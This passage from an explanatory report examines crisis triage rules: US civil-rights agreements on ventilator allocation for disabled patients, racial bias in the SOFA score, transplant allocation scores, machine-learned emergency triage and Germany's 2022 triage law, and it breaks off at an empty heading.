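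Better predictions would answer only part of the objection. White and Lo's score leaves out quality of life, so it avoids the fault that federal officials found in Oregon's Medicaid list in 1992. But a disability that shortens life still lowers a person's priority, and many people with such disabilities have already had worse health and worse care. Ennis and colleagues add that Black, Hispanic and Native American people have more chronic disease than white people, so the same points would lower their priority more often.

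Fear of the rules can also do harm. Laura Halvorson, a Texan with muscular dystrophy who uses a ventilator 24 hours a day, said in The Arc's *Amidst Nationwide COVID-19 Surge, Health and Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval* that she had worried during a hospital stay that staff would give her ventilator to someone else.

The life-years argument is strongest when a patient will almost certainly die within months, and weakest for someone like Ben, whose lung disease may shorten his life by a decade. Within weeks, the University of Pittsburgh's April revision (2020) kept the extra points only for patients with a severely limited life expectancy. Ben would then have scored 2 and ranked ahead of Anna.

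### The federal resolutions

On 28 March 2020 the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces discrimination law for the federal health department (HHS), warned hospitals not to deny care because of stereotypes or judgments about a disabled person's quality of life or relative worth. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) lists the agreements that followed.

The first case concerned Alabama, whose 2010 criteria allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". *Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities* quotes an appendix that seems less certain, calling people with severe intellectual disabilities possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. The paper then points out that people with such disabilities now live into their sixties on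 average. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020 but left the old criteria on some state websites. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state agreed to disown the old criteria and not to write similar exclusions or strict age cutoffs again.

Pennsylvania's plan was closer to White and Lo's. It excluded nobody by diagnosis, but complainants said it lowered the priority of patients with listed disabilities. HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) reports that the state removed the automatic penalties and required individual assessment of each patient.

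The June agreement with Tennessee went much further. The state's original plan would allegedly have denied ventilators to people with conditions such as advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer and dementia. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020), the state dropped long-term life expectancy as a criterion and told hospitals to consider only the risk of imminent death. It also told them not to reassign a ventilator that a disabled patient had brought from home. DREDF, a disability-rights group behind the complaint, called the agreement a national precedent in *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar*.

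Later agreements mostly followed Tennessee's:

| Plan | Diagnosis | Long-term survival | Age | Patient's own ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, April 2020 | No singling out of certain disabilities | Not mentioned | No strict cutoffs | Not mentioned |
| Pennsylvania, April 2020 | No automatic penalty | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Tennessee, June 2020 | No exclusions | Struck out | No penalty for needing more treatment because of age | Protected |
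| Utah, August 2020 | No exclusions | Struck out | No exclusions | Protected |
| North Carolina and two Texas regional bodies, January 2021 | No exclusions | Struck out | No specific change listed | Protected |
| Arizona, May 2021 | No exclusions | Struck out | No discrimination by age | Protected |

Utah also promised that staff would not pressure patients into giving up life-sustaining treatment, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). The state kept its age tie-breaker after the agreement and removed it in November 2020, according to Center for Public Representation's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent* (2020). By January 2021 OCR was advising that a plan may not list age as a reason for lower priority, even as one factor among many. Arizona's agreement was the tenth of the pandemic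 and the first under President Biden, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021).

Under all these plans, hospitals could still rank patients by their chance of surviving the immediate illness. OCR never objected to saving as many patients as possible, so American regulators did not prohibit offsetting but restricted the information hospitals could use to do it. They also did not ban ex-post triage, in which a hospital takes a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The protection for personal ventilators does not cover hospital-owned ones.

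Disability can also distort the SOFA score, which is used to estimate short-term survival. Part of the score comes from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which tests whether patients open their eyes, speak and move. A fully alert patient who has never been able to speak scores 11 out of 15 on the scale, which adds 2 points to the SOFA score. If the patient's other organs account for 5 points, those 2 points raise the total to 7 and the priority score from 1 to 2. The later agreements therefore required hospitals to make reasonable modifications to the score for disabled patients. For this patient, a triage officer could disregard the inability to speak.

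### How much the agreements changed

OCR closed the complaints against Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah without finding anyone liable. Utah's agreement came from voluntary mediation by OCR, so it produced no court ruling that other states had to follow. After the Arizona agreement, a lawyer quoted in the Bazelon Center's *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) said that states with similar standards must change them.

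Ennis and colleagues examined the 32 state triage procedures available in June 2023 and found that 27 restricted care for patients with listed conditions or with limited expected survival after leaving hospital. Eleven excluded patients with certain conditions, and 21 had triage officers predict survival after discharge. The Montana and Oklahoma procedures called for a ten-year survival forecast for cancer patients.

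The figure of 27 overstates the resistance to OCR. It includes Utah, whose remaining exclusions cover emergencies that are almost immediately fatal, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to treatment. Four states looked only six months ahead, which may be compatible with OCR's February 2022 guidance against considering survival "long after hospital discharge". But Pennsylvania was still using a five-year prognosis three years after OCR closed the complaint against it.

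### What hospitals did

ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a federal review, found that nine state governments had declared crisis standards. Another 42 jurisdictions, including Washington, DC, had not, although hospitals in at least 39 of them faced crisis conditions.

The declarations varied so much that lists of them differ. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022) lists New Hampshire in April 2020, Arizona that June, New Mexico that December and Alaska in October 2021. Colorado activated its standards only for hospital staffing and ambulance services. Idaho activated its standards in its northern districts on 6 September 2021 and statewide ten days later, according to the American Hospital Association's *As Idaho Activates Crisis Standards of Care*.

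Declaring crisis standards of care allowed hospitals to ration treatment but rarely led them to use a triage score. Arizona's health director said that some hospitals came close to using the standards in summer 2020 but none did, according to *Arizona revises crisis standards of care after federal complaint* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a National Academy of Medicine paper, found that apparently no hospital in Arizona or New Mexico had used ventilator triage. The paper was published before the declarations in Idaho and Alaska.

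Providence Alaska Medical Center in Anchorage probably came closest. It adopted crisis standards on 11 September 2021, when it was short of ventilation equipment, dialysis staff and dialysis machines. Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska reports five new COVID-19 deaths and 2000 infections* (2021) mentions a triage team with a specific formula. The hospital could give continuous dialysis to only two of the four patients who needed it, according to KTOO's *How Alaska's largest hospital reached its tipping point*.

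One night, doctors at an Alaska hospital had to choose who would get the last intensive care bed: a patient already at the hospital or someone in a remote community who needed emergency surgery. The Press Democrat's *In Alaska's COVID crisis, doctors must decide who lives and who dies* reports that they discussed it and gave the bed to a patient in the emergency room, whom they thought they had a better chance of saving. The other patient died. This was rationing, but it seems to have rested on the doctors' judgment. No confirmed case has emerged in which an American hospital refused or removed a ventilator because of a patient's score.

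Fear of lawsuits may be one reason. Most states gave doctors no extra legal protection, and ASPR TRACIE concluded that this practically ruled out structured triage. Instead, much of the rationing depended on where patients happened to be. Small rural hospitals could not find anywhere to send patients who needed intensive care, surgery or dialysis, and some of those patients died preventable deaths. The National Academy of Medicine paper also warns that doctors may withhold scarce treatment from nursing home residents and call it futile. OCR could not find these implicit tradeoffs by reading a state's plan.

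The University of Pittsburgh's later policy, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), addressed part of this problem by allowing a hospital to start triage only after robust efforts to transfer patients elsewhere had failed.

### Points for race

When COVID-19 treatments such as monoclonal antibodies ran short, Utah and Minnesota used scores to decide who got them, ranking patients by their risk of severe illness. Higher-risk patients came first, the opposite of ventilator triage, because the drugs did the most good for people likely to become very ill. Diabetes, for example, moved a patient up the list.

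Both states also counted race as a risk factor. Utah added 2 points for patients who were Hispanic or not white. Minnesota's scoring framework gave patients of colour 2 points, the same as for being 65 or older. COVID-19 had hospitalised and killed members of several minority groups at much higher rates than white people. Both states dropped the points in January 2022 after the conservative group America First Legal threatened to sue. No court ruled on whether the points were lawful.

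Supporters could say that the points measured risk, not the worth of anyone's life. Opponents could answer that race is a poor guide to an individual's risk, since a healthy young patient got the same 2 points as a poor, chronically ill one. The National Academy of Medicine paper lists further objections, including the difficulty of deciding who belongs to a group and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

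Some planners used neighbourhood deprivation instead of race. *Simulating crisis triage* (2026) tested a version of the Pittsburgh score that subtracts a point for patients from the most deprived areas, which raises their priority. This avoids classifying anyone by race, but it helps rich patients who live in those areas and misses poor patients who live elsewhere. The Network for Public Health Law thought even deprivation indices might face legal challenges.

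### The 2024 rules

In May 2024 HHS turned parts of its pandemic guidance into regulations, including one set that implements section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. Section 504 bans disability discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including most hospitals. Under 45 CFR 84.56, these organizations may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, or because they believe a disabled person would burden others or has a life that is worth less. They may still refuse a treatment that is clinically inappropriate for that patient.

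The next section, 84.57, prohibits using any measure that places less value on extending life because of disability to deny someone a service or offer it on worse terms. Congress had applied this idea to Medicare in 2010, and the section extends it to hospitals and state Medicaid programs. A hospital would break this rule if it scored a year of Ben's life at 0.6 and refused him treatment because of that score.

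It is less clear whether the hospital could give Ben 2 points because he is expected to die sooner, since it would be counting fewer years without treating any year as worth less. His lawyers would have a better argument under another part of the regulations, which bars criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary. A court would then have to decide whether saving life-years is necessary to an intensive care unit's work.

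The other set of regulations implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Under 45 CFR 92.210, health providers that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The definition includes non-automated tools, so it covers a paper triage score as well as an AI model.

Since 1 May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Age, which White and Lo use as a tie-breaker, would clearly be such an input. The rule does not ban its use outright, whereas Germany's Road Traffic Act forbids driverless cars from weighing lives by age.

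The duty to search has a large gap. A model that predicts survival from postcodes and past medical spending might disadvantage Black patients even if none of its inputs measures race. The general ban would still apply to a discriminatory result, but the provider would have no specific duty to look for one. Enforcement depends largely on complaints and on reviews that OCR chooses to open, and patients are much less likely to notice bias inside a model than a published list of excluded diagnoses.

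Lawsuits against the two sets of rules have mostly concerned other provisions. In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the section 1557 rule's gender identity provisions, but not section 92.210. Texas and 16 other states sued over the section 504 rule in September 2024 and at first asked the court to declare section 504 itself unconstitutional. The states included Alabama and Utah, which had both settled triage complaints in 2020. In January 2026 nine of the states filed a narrower complaint, aimed mainly at the duty to serve disabled people outside institutions. A ruling limited to that duty would leave the provisions on medical treatment and the value of life in force.

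## How well triage and transplant scores work

The fairness of most American triage plans depends partly on how well the SOFA score predicts who will survive the immediate illness, and it often predicts this poorly. Transplant systems also use published scores to choose between patients, but they have far more experience testing and correcting those scores.

### A score built to describe illness

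European intensive care specialists designed SOFA at a meeting in Versailles in 1994. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, using measurements most hospitals already take. For the kidneys, it mainly uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A level below 1.2 mg/dL scores 0, 1.2 to 1.9 scores 1, 2.0 to 3.4 scores 2, 3.5 to 4.9 scores 3, and anything higher scores 4.

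SOFA's designers wanted to record how organ failure develops from day to day. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (Moreno, Rhodes et al., 2023) explains that predicting outcomes was never the score's main purpose, so it has no equation for turning points into a probability of death. Other scores, such as APACHE, have one and also account for age and diagnosis.

Triage planners chose SOFA anyway. Patients with more organ failure do die more often, and a triage officer can work out the score from a few routine tests. The score also leaves out age, diagnosis and race, which probably appealed to planners worried about discrimination. In one survey of American hospitals, 20 of 26 triage policies used SOFA.

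The scoring rules count a missing test as normal. Doctors most often skip the test for bilirubin, a measure of liver function, because they assume the result will be fine. Of two equally ill patients, the one who has had fewer tests can therefore look healthier and get a ventilator sooner. *Describing organ dysfunction in the intensive care unit*, a study of 20,000 patients, found that 22.9% of those admitted with scores of 15 to 19 survived, yet White and Lo's model policy gives its worst rating to anyone with a score of 12 or more.

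### Ventilated patients with COVID-19

Researchers usually use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a score ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that the score rated a randomly chosen patient who died as sicker than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on 675 adults with COVID-19 pneumonia in 18 intensive care units in the southwestern United States. All had received oxygen for at least four hours before going on a ventilator. The researchers used the worst readings from the 48 hours before ventilation, when a triage officer would have needed the score. About 60% died or went into hospice care. SOFA had an AUC of 0.59, against 0.66 for age alone, according to Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021).

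ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* gives the likely reason. Most of these patients had one failing organ system, the lungs, and scored 0 or 1 for each of the others, so their scores did little to distinguish them. The middle half had total scores between 4 and 8, which White and Lo's policy would have converted to 1 or 2 priority points.

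SOFA does better in ordinary intensive care units, where patients have a wider range of illnesses and its AUC is usually around 0.7 to 0.8. But hospitals are most likely to run out of ventilators when thousands of people have the same lung disease.

### When the same score means different risks

A score can rank patients well within each racial group and still be unfair between groups, if the same number of points means a different risk of death. Researchers can check this by comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths in each group, which statisticians call assessing calibration.

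In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021), Ashana, Anesi and colleagues studied 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. So did LAPS2, a score based on laboratory results that ranked patients by risk more accurately overall (AUC 0.76, against 0.68 for SOFA). In a simulation of a popular triage plan, the errors wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority group. According to Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, these patients made up about 81% of the Black patients in the lower priority groups.

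In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021), Sarkar, Martin and colleagues examined 166,751 intensive care admissions in two databases. For every 100 deaths that APACHE predicted in each group, 67 Black patients and 76 white patients died. SOFA does not predict deaths this way, so the researchers compared death rates within bands of SOFA scores. In several bands, Black patients died at lower rates than white patients.

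Black patients in these databases were younger on average, which would help them survive, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because APACHE already adjusts for age. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that Black and Hispanic patients may be closer to their normal health than their test results imply, for example because some have had high creatinine for years.

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) found evidence for this in 111,885 intensive care stays. At the same kidney score, Black patients had 9% lower odds of dying than white patients. The blood-clotting score erred by about as much in the other direction, and the other four organ scores showed no significant difference. The Miller and Sarkar studies had one database in common, so their results are not fully independent.

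Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients with equally good kidneys, and in Miller's data they were also more likely to have a history of kidney disease (20.4% against 11.9%). The table shows what this can do to three imaginary patients who all have the same chance of survival:

| | White patient | Black patient with equally good kidneys | Black patient with stable, long-term kidney disease |
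|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Kidney points | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Points for other organs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SOFA score | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Priority points under White and Lo's policy | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If only patients with 1 priority point get ventilators, the white patient gets one and the two Black patients do not, even though the score does not include race.

The number of people this would affect is less certain. Miller and colleagues raised the SOFA cutoff for Black patients until those who qualified for treatment were as likely to die as the white patients who qualified. They had to raise it by 2 points, which implied that SOFA would wrongly exclude up to 15.6% of Black patients in a severe shortage.

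I think this estimate is too high. The death rate among everyone who qualifies depends heavily on patients with very low scores, whom the hospital would treat under either cutoff. Subtracting the paper's counts for one triage system from those for another gives the death rates just above the strictest cutoff:

| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
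| 6 or 7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |

Among patients with a SOFA score of 6 or 7, the racial gap in death rates is 1.7 percentage points, while each extra SOFA point adds 3 to 4 percentage points to the death rate. The bias near the cutoff therefore equals roughly half a SOFA point. A 2-point correction would put a Black patient with a score of 7 ahead of a white patient with a score of 6, even though the white patient was probably slightly more likely to survive. These rates are not adjusted for differences between hospitals, but they suggest a real bias that is smaller than the headline figure.

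### When the score is accurate

Correcting the score would not make the outcomes equal. In spring 2020, six hospitals in the Boston area scored their intensive care patients in case they ran out of ventilators, which they never did. Riviello and colleagues analysed 498 of these patients in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*. The score, which combined SOFA with long-term prognosis, predicted deaths about equally well for Black and white patients. But 15.2% of Black patients were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else, because a larger share of them were severely ill. Because the study included only 79 Black patients, the difference was barely statistically significant.

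The researchers then simulated shortages among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone who lost a ventilator would die. When the hospitals were 30 ventilators short, using the score led to 8 extra deaths, compared with 23 under a lottery. When they were 140 short, the score led to 76 extra deaths and the lottery to 88. In the larger shortage, using the score would have caused the deaths of 44% of the Black patients and 29% of the others, but the lottery did not clearly help any racial group. These results favour the score over a lottery, though less strongly when ventilators are very scarce.

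*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found no significant link between race and priority score among 1,127 patients at two other hospitals. Miller and colleagues reply that equal shares in each priority group can hide a bias if Black patients in the lower-priority groups would have survived more often.

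### Proposed corrections

Leaving creatinine out of the score is the simplest repair, and it reduced the racial error in Ashana and colleagues' data. But high creatinine can also be a sign of sudden kidney failure, which makes patients more likely to die.

Another option is to give Black patients a more lenient cutoff. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) accept in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* that this could counteract the bias, but they reject it on legal, political and practical grounds because it would openly prioritize patients by race. Utah and Minnesota had already stopped using points for race to allocate COVID-19 drugs when threatened with a lawsuit. Sarkar and colleagues warn that a simple adjustment for race might make disparities worse.

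Hermsen and colleagues would rather add age. They developed a formula at 12 hospitals in the Chicago area and tested it at 10 around St. Louis:

triage score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Each decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 35-year-old with a SOFA score of 9 gets 13.4, and a 75-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 18.8. The younger patient goes first because lower scores get priority, although SOFA alone would have put the older patient first.

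At the St. Louis hospitals, SOFA alone predicted deaths little better than chance (AUC 0.54), and adding age raised the AUC to 0.62. SOFA predicted a 13% death rate for patients under 40, of whom 5% died, and a 14% rate for those over 80, of whom 31% died. Adding age corrected most of this error but barely reduced the overestimate for Black patients. Their death rate was 12.0%, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and the formula with age predicted 13.4%.

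The legal objection to using age is that federal officials had pressed states to remove it from their plans. Hermsen and colleagues answer that the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 lets programs use age to approximate something they need to know but cannot practically measure. A patient's chance of survival seems to qualify, though no court has ruled on it. Using age to predict survival is easier to defend than favouring the young because they have lived less, but a 75-year-old can lose a ventilator under either approach.

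*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated SOFA using 3.34 million patient records from nine countries, but the AUC rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 64,015 patients at a Boston hospital. It ranked patients by risk of death about equally well in every recorded racial group. However, the hospital had no race on record for 14.3% of patients, and they died almost twice as often as the average patient. The new score still ignores age, and among patients who scored 10, 19.3% of those under 45 died, compared with 24.5% of those aged 75 or over.

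As an alternative, Miller and colleagues mention reserving some ventilators for patients from disadvantaged areas and using the score only within each group. This addresses the problem in Boston, where an accurate score still put more Black patients last, but the hospital will sometimes pass over a patient with a better chance of survival.

### How the United States ranks lung patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the national transplant waiting list in the United States. It used to offer lungs from adult donors to 36 classes of patients in order, defined by distance, blood type and age, and ranked patients by medical need only within each class. A patient just outside a distance boundary could lose a lung to a healthier patient just inside it. To remove these rigid boundaries, OPTN introduced a single score out of 100 on 9 March 2023, according to the Lung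 Transplant Foundation's *Transplant Talk* (2023).

The table combines the original weights from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* with the revised weights from *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*. Both documents are from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system.

| Component | Who gets more points | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
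| Survival on the waiting list | Patients likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | Patients likely to live longer in the five years after it | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type | Patients with fewer compatible donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies | Patients whose immune systems would reject more donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height | Patients whom fewer donors' lungs would fit | 5 | 4.7 |
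| Childhood | Patients who joined the list before turning 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past donation | Patients who once donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | Patients whom the lungs can reach more easily | 10 | 15 |

Anyone can read the tradeoffs from these weights. Childhood is worth 80% as much as the maximum for urgency (18.9 ÷ 23.6), so a 17-year-old with no urgency points ties with an otherwise equal adult who has 80% of them. A patient who joins the list on or after their 18th birthday gets no points for childhood. Federal officials had objected to much smaller uses of age in ventilator plans, where age often only broke ties.

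The revision raised placement efficiency to 15 points and shrank every other component by the same proportion. The relative weights of urgency and survival stayed the same, but a patient can now more often outrank a sicker one because the organ is easier to deliver to them.

OPTN asked for public comments from August to October 2020 using *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020), which contains its own ethical and legal analysis. OPTN set some of the weights through several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers priorities from people's choices. The lung committee then asked for more work on how different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients, as the transplant researcher Valapour and co-authors describe. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2021) shows an online tool that let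 anyone change the weights and see how the order of patients changed.

### Kidneys and livers

Kidney allocation had a racial problem almost the reverse of SOFA's. Americans who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A widely used equation from 2009 estimated this from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 and couldn't start building up time until the disease got worse, while a white patient with the same test result could start at once.

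OPTN banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old equations had delayed and credit them with the lost time. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had gained waiting time.

The multiplier and the criticism of SOFA both rested on the observation that Black patients have higher creatinine for a given level of kidney function. Correcting for this makes Black patients look healthier, which can help them by raising their priority for a ventilator but harm them by lowering it for a kidney. That is a good reason to test a race correction's effects before adopting it.

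Britain's dispute is about age. Since 2018, its Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one, counting only the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 4.6 of those years with a new liver and 3.6 without, a benefit of 1.0 years, while a 62-year-old would live for 4.2 with it and 1.9 without, a benefit of 2.3 years. The 62-year-old would get the liver, even though over a lifetime the younger patient might have gained 35 years and the older one 12.

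In 2023, some liver specialists complained that patients under 45 could rarely score high enough to get priority. The scheme's defenders can reply that it is meant to save people who would otherwise die soon, and that longer forecasts are less reliable. That justifies putting urgent patients first, but the five-year limit still leaves out most of the years a young patient could lose.

Attia and colleagues pointed out in *The Lancet* in 2023 that the model also implausibly predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than similar patients without cancer. Doctors usually list cancer patients for transplant only if their tumours are small, so those in the training data may have been unusually healthy. Researchers could spot this because they could enter imaginary patients and check whether the predictions made medical sense.

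### Why transplant rankings are accepted

Despite these disputes, few people argue that doctors should stop ranking transplant patients, partly because organs are always scarce. A carmaker can promise to avoid dilemmas with better brakes, and a hospital can look for a free ventilator elsewhere, but whoever allocates a lung knows that someone else on the list will go without. Transplant systems also avoid the hardest part of ventilator triage, which is taking a ventilator away from a patient who is already using it.

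Medical criteria help too, but they don't account for all the points. The points for past donors are partly a reward, and those for children reflect a view about who should come first. Public consultation gave people a chance to object to such choices, a chance most patients never had with triage plans written in a few weeks.

Transplant scores are in constant use, which is probably the most important difference between them and triage scores. Thousands of patients a year receive organs or die waiting, so officials can see who is losing out and change the weights. Within months of the lung score being introduced, OPTN found that patients with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than intended and changed the points for blood type. Hospitals hardly ever used their ventilator scores, so researchers had to look for bias in the records of patients who had all been treated.

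### Machine-learned triage in emergency departments

Emergency departments also rank patients every day, though mostly to decide who waits rather than who goes without treatment. American nurses commonly sort patients into five levels of urgency. Sax and colleagues reported in 2023 that nurses at 21 Californian hospitals had chosen the wrong level in about a third of 5.3 million visits. Most of these errors overstated the patient's urgency. Nurses underestimated urgency in 3.3% of visits, and did so more often for Black patients than for white patients.

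Some hospitals use machine-learning software to estimate a patient's risk from vital signs, symptoms and medical history and suggest a triage level to the nurse. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2025 that triage became more accurate and patients moved through the department faster after three emergency departments introduced such a tool. They compared the departments before and after the introduction, so other changes at the hospitals could account for some of the improvement.

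Hermsen and colleagues know of no hospital that has used a complex machine-learned model to ration life support. Such a model might predict deaths better than SOFA, but they doubt that public health agencies will adopt one until people understand and trust these models more.

Bias could also be harder to find in these tools, depending on what they learn to predict. Software trained to predict admission to intensive care learns which patients doctors admitted, and these may not be the patients who needed intensive care. If doctors admitted too few patients from one group, the software would rate that group as less urgent, yet it would appear accurate when tested against the same admission records.

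## Germany's triage law and its annulment, 2020 to 2026

When the pandemic began, Germany had no law on whom hospitals should treat if intensive care ran out. On 25 March 2020, DIVI, the country's association for intensive care and emergency medicine, published guidance that it had agreed with seven other medical societies. The guidance was not binding, but doctors widely referred to it.

### Guidance in place of a law

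DIVI wanted scarce beds to go to the patients most likely to survive the acute illness with intensive care. Doctors were to compare everyone who needed a bed, including patients already in one, so the guidance allowed ex-post triage. The guidance treated serious additional illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor chance of survival, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021).

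The guidance referred doctors to a frailty scale designed for older people, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). Anyone who depends on others for all personal care scores 7, whatever the reason and even if they are in no danger of dying soon. A 30-year-old with a spinal injury could therefore get the same score as an 85-year-old in a nursing home, although the younger patient might be much more likely to survive pneumonia.

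Two days after DIVI gave its advice, the German Ethics Council, which advises the federal government and parliament, said that the state may not put a value on human lives and so may not prescribe whom doctors should save, though medical societies could suggest criteria. The Council reasoned that if several patients need one free ventilator, a doctor who chooses among them does not kill the others, because nobody could have saved them all. But if every ventilator is in use, taking one from a patient who still needs it is unlawful, even to save someone else. The Council expected the courts to be lenient with a doctor who did this conscientiously, much as they may excuse a driver who kills one person to save several.

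This gave parliament a principled reason not to legislate on triage. It passed many pandemic laws over the next 21 months, but none on who should get a bed when there were too few.

### The duty to protect disabled patients

Nine people lodged a constitutional complaint about parliament's inaction, and the Federal Constitutional Court found it admissible for eight of them. The complainants had physical impairments, depended on assistance, and feared that doctors would treat their disabilities as additional illnesses or as frailty. In July 2020 the court refused them an interim order because it saw no specific risk that hospitals would run out of capacity. On 16 December 2021 it ruled in their favour, finding that the risk had existed all along (case 1 BvR 1541/20).

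The complainants did not have to show that any hospital had turned away a disabled patient. Welfare organizations and other experts told the court that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life, work under great time pressure and usually have no training in disabled patients' needs. The German Medical Association conceded that triage decisions could involve subjective elements. DIVI warned that hospitals would often improvise.

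The judges accepted ranking patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, since this does not involve judging the worth of a life. They objected to ranking by long-term survival because it would regularly put disabled patients last if their disability shortened their lives, or if doctors wrongly assumed that it did. The court thought DIVI's guidance did not clearly rule out ranking by long-term survival. In an April 2020 press release, DIVI had called illnesses that shorten life expectancy a significant factor, which it corrected in another release that July.

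The Basic Law forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. This ban directly binds the state but not private hospitals, so the court relied on the state's duty to protect disabled people from discrimination by others. The court usually lets parliament decide how to fulfil such a duty, and finds a breach only if parliament has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate. Here parliament had done nothing effective, although lives were at stake and the people at risk could not protect themselves. The court ordered parliament to act as soon as possible.

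The court left the choice of means to parliament, which could write criteria into law, require several people to make each decision, demand written records or improve training. The court repeated the principle from its 2006 judgment on hijacked airliners that human dignity "prohibits any weighing of life against life", but held that parliament could still set criteria for allocating scarce treatment. The Ethics Council had thought the state should not set such criteria.

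These two positions are harder to reconcile than the court suggested. A hospital that always gives the next bed to the patient most likely to survive will tend to save as many people as possible, even if no doctor compares one life with five. The best defence of holding both positions is that patients who don't get a bed die of their illness, whereas the state would have killed the airline passengers, but this defence is much weaker when a doctor disconnects someone's ventilator.

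Dederer (2021) argued in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage* that a rule protecting disabled patients would make sense only as part of a general triage law, so parliament would in effect have to write one, which it did within a year.

### Section 5c

Section 5c of the Infection Protection Act took effect on 14 December 2022. It required doctors to allocate scarce intensive care solely by each patient's current and short-term probability of survival, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany*. The law applied only if a communicable disease had at least contributed to the shortage, so it did not cover a hospital overwhelmed by a train crash.

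Section 5c barred doctors from considering disability, age, frailty, quality of life or longer-term life expectancy. They could consider another illness only if it considerably reduced the patient's chance of surviving the current one. Under White and Lo's American policy, 45-year-old Ben did not get the last ventilator because he had chronic lung disease. Under section 5c he would have got it, as long as he was still more likely than Anna to survive the next few weeks.

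The ban on considering age is harder to justify, because age does affect short-term survival, as Hermsen and colleagues' results from St. Louis show. Section 5c listed age among the criteria that do not affect short-term survival. A doctor could have argued that this allowed considering age whenever it did affect survival, but that reading would have made the ban almost meaningless. Parliament may have accepted less accurate predictions to keep prejudice out of triage decisions.

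Two doctors experienced in intensive care had to examine the patient independently and agree on the decision. If they disagreed, a third doctor joined them and the majority decided. If the patient was disabled, the doctors also had to consider advice from someone with relevant expertise, unless there was no time. Doctors could have used a score or software to estimate survival, but the decision had to remain theirs.

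Finally, section 5c banned ex-post triage, meaning that doctors could not reallocate a ventilator already given to a patient. Federal officials in the United States, by contrast, had left hospitals free to take back their own ventilators.

### What the ex-post ban costs

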